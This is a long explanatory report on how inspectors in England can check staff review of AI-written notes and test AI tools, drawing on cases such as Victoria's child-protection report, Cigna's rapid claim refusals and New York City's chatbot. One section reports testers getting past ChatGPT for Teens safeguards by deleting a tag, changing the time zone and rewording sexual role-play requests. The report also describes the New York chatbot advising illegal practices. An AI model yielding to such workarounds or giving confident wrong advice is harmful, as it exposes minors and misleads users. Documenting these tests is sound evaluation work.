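Outside the laboratory, busy staff may not read the drafts. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading 248 AI-written notes would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. Editing takes longer, at an average of 4.5 minutes per draft for clinicians in simulations, according to the review *For the record*. At these rates, a GP with 30 consultations a day would spend about 22 minutes reading drafts, or two and a quarter hours if every draft needed that much editing. If the practice has already filled the time saved with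 more patients, the GP has to find time for checking elsewhere.

Checking feels pointless when errors are rare. Suppose a nurse spends 45 seconds checking each AI-written note and notices every serious error. If one note in 20 has such an error, she finds one every 15 minutes on average. If the developer improves the tool so that only one note in 200 has one, she finds one every two and a half hours. The remaining errors may be just as dangerous, but she has much less reason to expect one in the next note.

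Some outputs are also hard to check. An omission, for example, leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as checking gets harder. But checking is still worthwhile. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent.

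### A court report in Victoria

In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), describes the case. The court report mentioned that the father had used one of the child's dolls for sexual purposes, but later counted the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed how well the parents supported the child's development.

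The worker's manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week later, a lawyer in the department read it before a hearing and noticed unusual language and a poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted another. OVIC found that the errors hadn't changed any decision about the child.

The worker, who later resigned, admitted using ChatGPT but claimed to have checked its text and to have removed names before entering anything. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names. Colleagues reported demonstrations in which the worker typed in clients' names. Removing every name and putting it back would also have used up the time the worker was trying to save with ChatGPT, and someone careful enough to do that would surely have noticed the doll.

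A lay inspector could have found the contradiction about the doll by reading the whole report. Looking for prose that sounded like AI worked less well. The department reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found 100 with possible signs of ChatGPT use, such as American spelling or gushing praise of parents. The reviewers often couldn't tell whether bad content came from ChatGPT or from bad practice, and they sometimes disagreed.

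Computer logs also didn't show whether staff checked what the AI produced. They recorded visits to the ChatGPT website by nearly 900 employees, almost 13 per cent of the workforce, over six months, but not what anyone had typed or received. When the department emailed these employees to ask for examples of how they used such tools, ten replied.

At the time of the court report, the department had online privacy courses and a policy on acceptable use of technology, but no specific rules on generative AI. OVIC decided that guidance alone couldn't manage the risk in child protection, so it ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff from November 2024. The department accepted that it had breached privacy rules but called the case an isolated incident. Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records a state MP questioning the children's minister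 about the case that October.

The order required the blocks to stay in place until 5 November 2026. OVIC's guidance for the whole state public sector, *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), still cites the case and warns that entering personal information into public AI tools may breach the state's privacy principles. Blocking a website on work computers doesn't stop staff from using it on their own phones, and the employer's logs won't record that use.

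### What checking leaves behind

A tool the provider has bought can leave much better traces than visits to a public website. One is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that staff reject or change. Inspectors can read all the traces below without technical knowledge, but each has at least two possible explanations.

| Trace | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds between draft and signature | The output was very short, or the person had read it elsewhere | Nobody read it |
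| Many minutes between draft and signature | Somebody checked it carefully | The note sat open while the person did something else |
| Few edits | The drafts are good | Staff accept whatever appears |
| Many edits | Staff catch errors, or adapt drafts to their own specialty | The drafts are poor, and staff may be missing other errors |
| Low override rate | The tool is good | Nobody checks |
| High override rate | Staff are vigilant | The tool is bad, or staff ignore it even when it is right |
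| The same recorded reason every time | The software offers only a short menu | Staff click on the first option |
| No cases referred to a senior colleague | Staff can settle their doubts themselves | Staff have no doubts, or are afraid to raise them |
| Many cases referred | Staff know the limits of the tool and of their own knowledge | Staff don't understand the tool, or aren't allowed to reject its output |
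| Tool never switched off | There has been no reason to | Nobody has the authority, or nobody is looking |
| Tool switched off for some tasks | Somebody found a problem and acted | Staff have moved to a tool that nobody approved |

An inspector usually has to look at some of the cases behind the number to tell which reading is right. If a school's AI tool marks essays and teachers give "professional judgement" as the reason for all 40 marks they changed, she can pick three of those essays and ask the teachers what was wrong with the tool's mark. A teacher who remembers that the tool penalised a pupil for quoting dialect has clearly read the essay.

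Choosing not to use a tool for some tasks can show good judgement. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, with social workers who use AI transcription in 17 local authorities. Some chose not to use it with certain families or in certain settings. Some spent minutes checking an output and others spent hours. Social workers had caught serious mistakes, including false reports of suicidal thoughts. Parker says it is unclear how much checking these outputs need, so an inspector can't yet hold social workers to a standard checking time.

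### A second per claim

Time records are better evidence that staff didn't check something than that they did. A doctor who signs a 170-word note three seconds after it appears hasn't read it on that screen. If she signs it after three minutes, she may have read it, or she may have been doing something else, such as answering the phone.

The best-known example comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. A Cigna algorithm, much simpler than today's generative AI, flagged claims in which the test or treatment didn't match the company's list for that diagnosis. A doctor had to sign each refusal. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

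At that speed, doctors spent about 100 hours on the 300,000 refusals. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. An inspector can make the same calculation for any tool if she knows how many outputs staff approved and how many hours they had to review them.

Former employees told the reporters that Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that 50 took ten seconds. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled. Managers used it to track output, but it also provided evidence that nobody was reading the files.

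Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. According to one of its own documents, Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against these refusals, so a low number of appeals would have proved as little as New York's low number of complaints.

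The Hospitalist reports that two members have since sued Cigna in a federal court in California. They allege that it failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state insurance rules require. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding.

An English inspector is unlikely to see anything on this scale, but batch approval is easy to recognise. If a care home's records show 40 notes signed between 06:51 and 06:53, the inspector can ask the person who signed them how she checked them. She may have read each note during the night and signed them all at the end, in which case the software may have recorded when she opened them.

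### What edits and overrides can show

The content of the edits matters more than their number. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre. Of the 713 edited passages, 40 per cent involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30 per cent symptoms and 27 per cent medication, while only about 7 per cent involved language and style (a passage could count in more than one group). The study included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they edit. But if a practice's edits change only punctuation and greetings, its doctors are editing quite differently from the clinicians in this study.

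Heavy editing of AI-drafted notes doesn't prove that the notes got better. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a simulation in which supervising doctors reviewed an AI system's consultations. The doctors often edited the notes, mostly to shorten and refine them, but independent raters found no significant improvement in the quality of care. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some clinicians edit more because their specialty has its own conventions or because insurers and lawyers are more likely to examine their notes.

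An inspector should compare people who do similar work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, the average share of words that each doctor changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. If two GPs in the same practice differed that much while using the same tool with similar patients, an inspector should ask both of them why, because the one who edits more might be spending time on unnecessary changes.

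The override rate also mixes good rejections with bad ones. Suppose two wards each get 1,000 outputs from a triage tool, of which 50 are wrong. Staff on ward A reject 45 wrong outputs and 5 correct ones, while staff on ward B reject 5 wrong outputs and 45 correct ones. Both wards have an override rate of 5 per cent, but staff accept 5 wrong outputs on ward A and 45 on ward B. To tell the wards apart, an inspector needs to know what happened to some of the patients, including some for whom staff accepted the tool's advice.

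High rates of discarding or editing AI output can be just as ambiguous. In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and set the AI draft aside for 42 per cent of them. When they did start from the draft, they kept more than a tenth of its text only 43 per cent of the time. They were clearly not accepting the drafts automatically, but a tool whose text is mostly discarded may not be worth having.

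Some tools have no override rate because they don't recommend a decision that staff could override. *Better Together* (2025) reports on a field experiment in which hundreds of child protection workers could see a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding which families to investigate. They were free to ignore the score, and they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions. Giving workers access to it improved children's wellbeing. To check how staff use a tool like this, an inspector would have to ask what part the score played in a particular decision.

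Signed notes sometimes contain errors that a lay reader can spot. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes and found that two had recorded physical examinations after telephone consultations. An inspector could check a practice's signed telephone notes for the same error. A temperature or blood pressure reading might be genuine, since patients can measure those at home, but a clinician can't feel a patient's abdomen over the phone.

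### Two hundred notes without a correction

Suppose that about 5 per cent of a tool's notes contain an error that staff should correct, and that staff have signed 200 notes without correcting any. If errors occur independently, each note has a 95 per cent chance of containing no such error, so the chance that all 200 contain none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. Staff have therefore almost certainly signed at least one note that needed correcting.

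The result depends heavily on the error rate:

| Share of notes with an error | Chance that 200 notes contain none |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 1 in 28,500 |
| 2% | About 1 in 57 |
| 1% | About 1 in 7 |
| 0.5% | More than 1 in 3 |

The inspector therefore has to know where the 5 per cent came from. One possible source is a pilot by Taylor and colleagues in the summer of 2024, in which doctors assessed 356 AI-drafted notes. They judged that 19 of them, or 5.3 per cent, contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. About a third of the 356 notes raised some concern, however small. The doctors were volunteers who rated their own patients' notes, and the tool has probably changed since, so the figure may be a poor guide to a different tool in an English care home in late 2026.

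Fox and colleagues found a much higher rate. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the 565 resulting notes. By their strict standard, 31.3 per cent of the notes contained at least one error. Two clinicians checked samples of these findings and agreed with 32 out of 33. But when the researchers varied the standard and the AI model that applied it, the share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28 to 97 per cent. An inspector therefore needs to know what counted as an error to interpret an error rate.

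Error rates from the provider's own work are usually more relevant. The GP practice with the AI scribe found errors in 4 of the 30 notes it checked, or 13 per cent. If one of its GPs then signed 40 notes without correcting any, the chance that all 40 were free of errors would be about 1 in 300. But because the practice checked only 30 notes, the true error rate could be as low as 4 per cent, and the chance would then be about 1 in 5.

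The inspector should also ask about these points before she relies on the calculation:

- Independence. Errors may cluster. If the 200 notes concern 20 residents, and the tool either gets a resident right every time or wrong every time, there are really only 20 chances for an error. The probability of none is then 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent.
- Missing corrections. Staff may correct the draft in another program before pasting it into the record. In the Davis pilot, technical problems meant that the developer could supply note-by-note editing figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes.
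- Errors that readers miss. The 1 in 28,500 is the chance that there was nothing to correct. If staff read every note but catch only half the errors, the chance of no corrections in 200 notes is about 1 in 158. That is still unlikely, but it's a far weaker basis for accusing anybody of not reading.

Even with these cautions, the calculation helps an inspector decide where to look. She can take 20 of the 200 notes and compare them with other evidence of what happened, such as recordings, medication charts or the memory of somebody who was there. If three are wrong, the manager has a problem whether staff skipped the checks or missed the errors, so the inspector doesn't need to prove which happened.

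### Planting errors on purpose

A provider can measure checking more directly by putting known errors into AI outputs and counting how many of those errors staff catch. The trial in Pakistan and the mammography experiment both used this method. Neither put a patient at risk, because the doctors in Pakistan worked on fictional cases and the radiologists were taking part in a study.

In a working hospital or care home, the safest version of this test uses invented patients in a training copy of the software. A manager might change a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams in one draft, delete an allergy from another and leave most drafts unchanged. The errors should resemble those the tool really makes, including omissions, because absurd mistakes are easy to spot and would make staff seem better at checking than they are. The weakness of this version is that people tend to read more carefully when they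 know they are being tested.

Planting errors in live records avoids that problem but creates worse ones. A patient could receive the false dose if the safeguard meant to remove it fails, and a colleague might read the note before anybody corrects it. Staff may reasonably feel their employer has tried to trick them, especially if a missed error leads to discipline. A provider that does this at all should tell staff in advance that tests take place, keep planted errors away from anything that affects treatment, and use the results to fix the process. Inspectors shouldn't plant errors in anyone's live records, but they can ask whether the provider has done any such test and what it changed afterwards.

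Small tests also give only a rough estimate. If staff catch 8 of 10 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 94 per cent. A carer who misses three planted errors in a row may still be checking, because someone who catches half of all errors will miss all three one time in eight.

Real errors can serve the same purpose without any deception. When the GP practice compared 30 notes with the recordings, it could also have counted how many of the tool's errors remained in the signed notes. If the drafts contained ten errors and the signed notes contained four, the GPs caught six. This is probably the best test available to most small providers, since it needs only the recordings and drafts and takes only an afternoon.

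### When staff know about the logs

Staff can game all of these records. Once they learn that inspectors look at reading times, they can leave notes open without reading them. If a manager sets a target for edits, staff can change "good" to "well" in every note. This would be ritualism again, with reading times and edit counts replacing a reviewer's initials, and it would take more time than it was worth.

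Inspectors can discourage gaming by not publishing thresholds and by asking for logs from the months before the provider knew about the visit. They can also concentrate on edits that can be compared with another record, such as a corrected warfarin dose, which should match the prescription. Minor edits, such as changes to punctuation, are weaker evidence because anyone can make them. A log that looks bad is usually more informative than one that looks good, because gaming tends to hide poor checking rather than invent convincing evidence of good checking.

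Monitoring can do harm even when nobody games it. A record of how long each carer spends on each note also tracks the carer's night at work, and managers can use it to push people to work faster, much as Cigna's scorecards ranked output. Carers who feel watched may stop using the approved tool and turn to a chatbot on their phones. A social worker who spends an hour checking one difficult transcript might look inefficient in a table, although she may be the one who catches a false report of suicidal thoughts.

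An inspector usually needs only totals for a team or a shift, and doesn't need to see individuals' records unless a pattern is extreme. A care home can also do without detailed logs if a deputy manager checks 20 notes a month against other records. This takes her an hour and a half, at four and a half minutes a note, and the carers can see what she is checking and why.

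## What can an inspector learn by trying the tool?

A deputy manager who compares 20 notes a month with other records learns something about the tool as well as the staff. An inspector can do a smaller check during a visit by giving the tool some work and looking at the result. She has to know what a good answer would be, as a former head teacher or nurse usually will.

### Tests that need no technical training

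In a school, an inspector can type what a 13-year-old might type at nine in the evening, such as a maths problem with spelling mistakes and a request for just the answer. She should write down what a good reply would contain before she presses enter, because it is easy to judge a fluent reply too generously after reading it.

An inspector can test a note-taking tool itself, and not just whether staff catch planted errors, by having two people read out a made-up conversation. The script should include details that are easy to get wrong, such as a drink a resident refused, a visit the family cancelled, and a dose the nurse first misstates and then corrects. The inspector can then count how many of, say, 12 such details the draft note gets right, and check whether it includes anything nobody said.

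She can also change one thing and repeat the request. For example, she might ask a tool for teachers to suggest a response to a pupil who threw a chair, first calling him Oliver and then Mohammed. A single pair of answers proves little, because the answers can vary even when the request stays the same. Even if the tool suggested suspension in six of ten tries for one name and two of ten for the other, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. That result would justify asking the developer for a proper test, but not accusing anyone of discrimination. Accents are easier to test, because two volunteers can read the same script into the same microphone and the inspector can count the words the tool gets wrong.

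Finally, the inspector can ask a member of staff to show her what happens when the tool is wrong. Given a bad draft on a test record, a carer should be able to correct it, find the earlier version and say whom she would tell. If the carer can't find the button that rejects a draft, the policy on human oversight has little practical effect.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about its rules. The web page said the chatbot was trained to provide official information. Reporters at The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, asked it the sort of questions a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. Their March 2024 article, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, reported that the chatbot said landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, restaurants could refuse cash and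 employers could take workers' tips. With narrow exceptions, all of this is illegal in the city.

Rosalind Black, the housing director at a legal aid charity, then tried the chatbot. It told her that landlords could lock tenants out and charge whatever rent they liked. These tests depended on knowing New York's laws, although The Markup also employs people with software skills.

Someone who asked the chatbot a question only once could have got the right answer and missed the problem. The chatbot once told a reporter, correctly, that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer.

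The testers also found that a safeguard often couldn't be used, because the page suggested that users verify answers through the links in them and the chatbot often gave no links. A city spokesperson replied that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers, which may well be true but doesn't help a landlord who acted on a wrong one.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. Reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said yes. The city later improved some answers and apparently limited which questions the chatbot would answer.

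*Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. A member of his transition team had seen the earlier reporting. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, nearly two years after the tests exposed its problems. Building its foundations had reportedly cost almost $600,000.

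### Posing as a teenager

A more recent test covered a product that many pupils use. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for the accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds. For its report *ChatGPT for Teens*, the American child-safety group Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Its testers posed as teenagers, mostly on accounts with teenage ages. The group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s.

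Some of the tests were very simple:

| Protection | What the testers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode | Deleted "@study" from the start of a message | ChatGPT completed every assignment |
| A homework reminder that offers the tutoring mode | Asked for finished homework with the mode off | The reminder appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT did the work in all 80 |
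| Quiet Hours, when a parent blocks the app | Changed the time zone on the device | The block no longer applied |
| Detection of children on adult accounts | Sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, and said they were 13 | No account switched to the teen version |
| Refusal of sexual role-play | Asked for romantic or sexual role-play | ChatGPT refused, but it played a partner when the wording was less direct |

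The first result is consistent with OpenAI's help page, which accurately describes Study Hours as a setting for how new chats start. But it would contradict a head teacher's assurance to parents that pupils couldn't get round the setting. An inspector should therefore ask what the school believes a safeguard does before testing it.

The test of parental alerts was less conclusive. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI then told the group that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked. Some of the test accounts had been linked that long and others had not. The group did not say how many were in each category, but it stood by its interpretation. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't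 work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the findings inaccurate and that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies.

Even if OpenAI is right about the timing, the test revealed a three-hour requirement that parents needed to know about. OpenAI added it to its help page only after seeing the draft report.

### What the Department for Education expects of school AI

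For English schools, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards, which the department updated on 19 January 2026. They are mainly for developers and suppliers, but schools can use them to choose tools. An inspector could check something by hand under most of the 13 headings. The tests in the right-hand column are suggestions and do not come from the department.

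| Heading | An example of what the department expects | A check by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose; educational use cases | The developer says what the product is for, and for whom | Compare this with what pupils use it for |
| Filtering | The product blocks harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages | Repeat a mildly unsuitable request late in a long chat, misspelt or in Polish |
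| Monitoring and reporting | The school's safeguarding lead gets alerts, and non-experts can understand the reports | Arrange a test alert, and ask the lead to explain last month's report |
| Security | Different users have different permissions | Log in as a pupil and look for teachers' functions |
| Cognitive development | Pupils get hints first, and a full solution only after a genuine attempt | Ask for the answer, then type "idk" as the attempt |
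| Emotional and social development | The product doesn't imply that it has feelings, and pupils can't bypass time limits | Ask whether it is your friend, and try to continue after the limit |
| Mental health | The product detects distress and directs the pupil to human help | Use only a specialist's script, with the safeguarding lead's agreement |
| Manipulation | The product doesn't flatter users or express unjustified confidence | Submit a poor essay plan and ask how good it is |
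| Privacy and data protection; intellectual property; design and testing; governance | The developer doesn't train models on pupils' work without permission, and tests new versions before release | None that would show much, because the evidence is in contracts and the developer's records |

The January update added the sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet the new expectations. These expectations are also among the easiest to test by hand. For example, an inspector can find out within a minute whether a revision chatbot says "I think", which the department wants products to avoid outside short role-plays.

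Other expectations are open to interpretation. For example, two inspectors could disagree about whether a half-finished sum is a "genuine learner attempt". The department is working with the University of Oxford on an online resource that will illustrate the standards, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined examples. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department also announced a certification scheme for educational technology in November 2026.

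### How little thirty good answers prove

The 3/*n* limit in the GP practice's check of 30 notes is called the rule of three, and it also applies when an inspector tries a tool. If the tool fails with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small *p*, the chance is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* is about 3 at the limit, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

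The rule is too rough for very small samples, so this table uses the exact formula.

| Tries, all good | The true failure rate could still be up to | Chance of catching a tool that fails 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 23% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 30 | 10% | 79% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost certain |

Common Sense Media currently expects a product to detect at least 95 per cent of clear disclosures of a crisis (*How we conduct AI risk assessments*). An inspector would need about 60 tries without a miss to be reasonably confident that a school's chatbot met that standard, but she might manage only ten in a visit.

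Tries that resemble one another count for less, as do notes about the same few residents. Sixty good answers about fractions don't show what the chatbot would do if a pupil wrote about a friend who was hurting herself.

One failure can disprove a claim that a tool always works. If a school says that its filter always blocks instructions for making weapons, and an inspector gets some on a pupil account, the claim is false. A single failure wouldn't contradict a claim that the filter blocks most such requests. The inspector should keep a screenshot and make sure that she didn't cause the failure herself, for instance by logging in as a teacher or testing an alert before it was active. She still wouldn't know how often the filter fails, because one failure in 30 tries is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about one in a thousand to one in six.

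A model can also be very good on average and still fail when someone asks again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on one try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86 per cent.

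Small error rates add up over repeated tries. A model with a 97 per cent chance of being right on each independent try has an 89 per cent chance of being right four times in a row (0.97⁴), but only a 40 per cent chance of being right 30 times in a row.

These figures probably exaggerate how often the best models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They may also understate how often some school tools fail, because a developer may well choose a smaller, cheaper model for a school product, and the lowest consistency score among 12 representative models was 18.6 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so if a tool marks photographs of handwritten work, the inspector should try it with a photograph as well as typed text.

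### Is it the tool that pupils use?

Developers can change a tool without telling the people who use it. The Markup's reporters twice asked the chatbot a question about withholding rent that a lawyer had already asked it, word for word, and got answers quite different from the one the lawyer received. The chatbot may have changed since the lawyer used it, or it may give varying answers to the same question.

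Common Sense Media had a similar problem when it tested ChatGPT. On 201 prompts that its advisers had judged to call for a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 per cent before the launch to 23 per cent after it. The group acknowledges that a change in the underlying model could have affected the comparison. During one test, ChatGPT also asked a tester to choose between two versions of a reply, so two pupils using it on the same afternoon may not have quite the same product.

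An inspector who tries the tool should record the date, the type of account and the exact words she typed. More usefully, a school can ask the same ten important questions every month. If an answer that was fine in May is wrong three times in a row in June, the school should ring the developer.

Another weakness of demonstrations is that the developer's account may contain tidy sample data or have stricter settings than the school's. New York's consumer department will have to watch for this when it holds the demonstrations it has promised. The inspector should ask for a test account with a pupil's permissions and use it on a school laptop. A new account may still not be enough. In the ChatGPT test, all four alerts came from two accounts that testers had used for weeks.

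An inspector should never test the tool with a real pupil's account. The Department for Education expects products for pupils to log what pupils type and alert staff to worrying messages, so an invented disclosure could end up in a real child's record or lead to a phone call to the child's parents. Using a test account with invented names avoids most of this, provided the safeguarding lead knows about the test and can delete the entries afterwards. Colleagues who record their voices to test a transcription tool should also know where the recordings go.

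### Should school inspectors do this?

By choosing not to evaluate tools directly, Ofsted avoids some problems. A few good answers can't show that a chatbot is safe, but a school or developer might still advertise that the chatbot had passed an inspector's test. Inspectors would ask different questions, so two schools with the same product could get different verdicts. Hundreds of inspectors would also waste time repeating tests that a specialist team could do once, and more thoroughly.

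Somebody has to test these tools, but it isn't clear who currently does. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee, the EDDS Institute argued that certification and procurement schemes for educational technology rely heavily on developers' documents, with limited independent checking of how products behave. Central testing would also miss mistakes in how individual schools set a product up. For example, a product may send alerts correctly in a laboratory, while one school's alerts go to a safeguarding lead who no longer works there.

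Ofsted is probably right that its inspectors shouldn't grade tools. They could still ask the school to demonstrate one, which would fit their job of judging whether leaders make sensible decisions. An inspector might ask a deputy head to open a test account and type in the request that worries staff most. If the chatbot immediately writes a whole essay, the deputy head might explain that this is why pupils use it only in supervised lessons. If the timetable confirms this, the school has dealt sensibly with a poor tool. If the deputy head is surprised by the essay, the school has probably never tried the tool as a pupil would.

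## Does a visit show ordinary practice?

A visit may not show how staff ordinarily use AI. Staff who know the date can prepare for it, and those who had no warning may still work more carefully once inspectors are in the building. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly in hospitals, and the size of each depends heavily on what they counted.

### Following one case

The Joint Commission builds its hospital visits around tracers, in which a surveyor (its term for an inspector) picks a patient and follows that person's care through the whole organisation. Its *Tracer Methodology Fact Sheet* says that surveyors tend to choose patients in high-risk areas, or those whose age, diagnosis or treatment will reveal most about how the hospital works. They look for problems within each step of care and between steps, such as when one ward hands a patient over to another.

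According to an older account, The Hospitalist's *Trace Improvement*, the surveyor starts where the patient is now, goes to where the patient first came in, and then visits the other places that provided care. Each tracer takes one to three hours, and a three-day visit includes about 11. That is far too few to estimate how often anything goes wrong, but a problem in one patient's case can lead the surveyor to check a whole system.

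English school inspectors now do something similar. Under Ofsted's *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* (2025), they choose about six pupils and look closely at each one's experience. The six should include, where relevant, a child in care and a child with an education, health and care plan, which sets out support for special needs. Inspectors also talk to staff who know the pupils well, according to The Key's *Case sampling*, a guide for school leaders.

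Nobody designed this method to detect AI, but it could reveal its use. If a school drafts its support plans with a chatbot, one of the six pupils may well have such a plan, and the inspector can ask the teaching assistant whether it describes the child she works with. One weakness is that school leaders supply the list from which inspectors choose. Leaders also accompany inspectors on their walks round lessons, although inspectors talk to pupils at break and lunch too.

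### Watching people who can't describe their care

The CQC and the University of Bradford developed the Short Observational Framework for Inspection (SOFI) for people who can't tell an inspector what their care is like, for instance because they have advanced dementia. An inspector sits in a lounge or dining room and watches one to five people. About every five minutes, she records how content each person seems, whether they are doing anything or in contact with anyone, and how well staff treat them, as Care Inspectorate Wales' *SOFI* (2023) describes. An hour with five residents produces about 60 entries. The Welsh inspectorate requires two days of training before inspectors use SOFI.

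The CQC uses SOFI results in a judgement only if other evidence supports them, according to its *Short observational framework for inspection*. The University of Bradford's *Short Observational Framework for Inspection (SOFI 2)* adds that SOFI is not a research tool and can't track change over time. An hour of good care might reflect a good home, a good carer or the effect of an inspector's presence on staff.

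SOFI could still be useful for checking AI-written notes, even in an hour when everyone is on their best behaviour. Suppose the inspector watches a resident from three to four o'clock and sees her leave her tea untouched. If the inspector reads in the home's note for that afternoon the next morning that the resident enjoyed a cup of tea, the note is wrong, whether or not the hour was typical. This works best if the inspector doesn't mention beforehand which notes she will read.

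Inspectors can learn about a longer period from private conversations with relatives and staff than from observation. A daughter who visits every Sunday has seen many more ordinary days than the inspector has, and a night carer knows whether anyone reads the drafts at six in the morning. Both are more likely to speak freely without the manager in the room.

### Fewer deaths in inspection weeks

The Joint Commission inspects hospitals without warning every 18 to 36 months. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used these inspections as a natural experiment. It compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it, from 2008 to 2012.

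| Died within 30 days of admission | Survey weeks | Surrounding weeks | Difference after adjusting for patients' characteristics (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | 0.12 points (0.01 to 0.22) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74) |

There were 244,787 admissions in survey weeks, so a difference of 0.12 percentage points would mean about 290 fewer deaths, with a confidence interval of about 25 to 540. To test whether chance could explain the drop, the researchers shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times. The real drop was larger than 99.5 per cent of the drops from shuffled dates.

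Barnett and colleagues think staff were more vigilant because someone was watching. In *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article by Miller, Barnett compared this to traffic slowing when drivers see a police officer. The patients in both groups were similar, and hospitals didn't admit fewer people during survey weeks, which counts against the idea that hospitals took easier cases.

But the researchers had no record of what staff did differently. Hospital-acquired infections did not fall, even though surveyors pay attention to them. More senior doctors might have been on the wards that week, or staff might have been interrupted less. Whatever the cause, mortality returned to its earlier level when the surveyors left.

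Although these visits were unannounced, inspectors couldn't be sure they were seeing an ordinary week. The effect on deaths was small, but deaths are a crude measure of how staff behave, since most patients would have lived or died regardless of who was visiting.

### A Danish trial of surprise visits

If preparation hides problems, surprise visits should find more of them. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues tested this in 23 Danish public hospitals (*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, 2017). They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with the surveyors and let it assume that the inspection would happen in the two days before it. Surveyors inspected 11 randomly chosen hospitals at that time and the other 12 about three months earlier.

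The surveyors used a tracer method to judge 113 indicators in each department they inspected, which produced 16,202 usable judgements. Hospitals fully met the indicator in 96.0 per cent of judgements on surprise visits and 96.5 per cent on announced ones. The researchers had expected the rate to be about 5 percentage points lower on surprise visits. The estimated difference was 0.6 points lower, with a confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher.

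This is good evidence that notice made little difference in that trial, but the hospitals had hardly any reason to prepare, because everyone had agreed that the results would stay private and wouldn't affect accreditation. Some managers who expected a visit may have done nothing special, particularly as Danish doctors were already complaining about the work accreditation caused. A care home that expects a published rating has much more at stake. An earlier pilot in Australia, which Ehlers and colleagues describe as the only previous study of the question, suggested that more organisations would fail if they were inspected at short notice.

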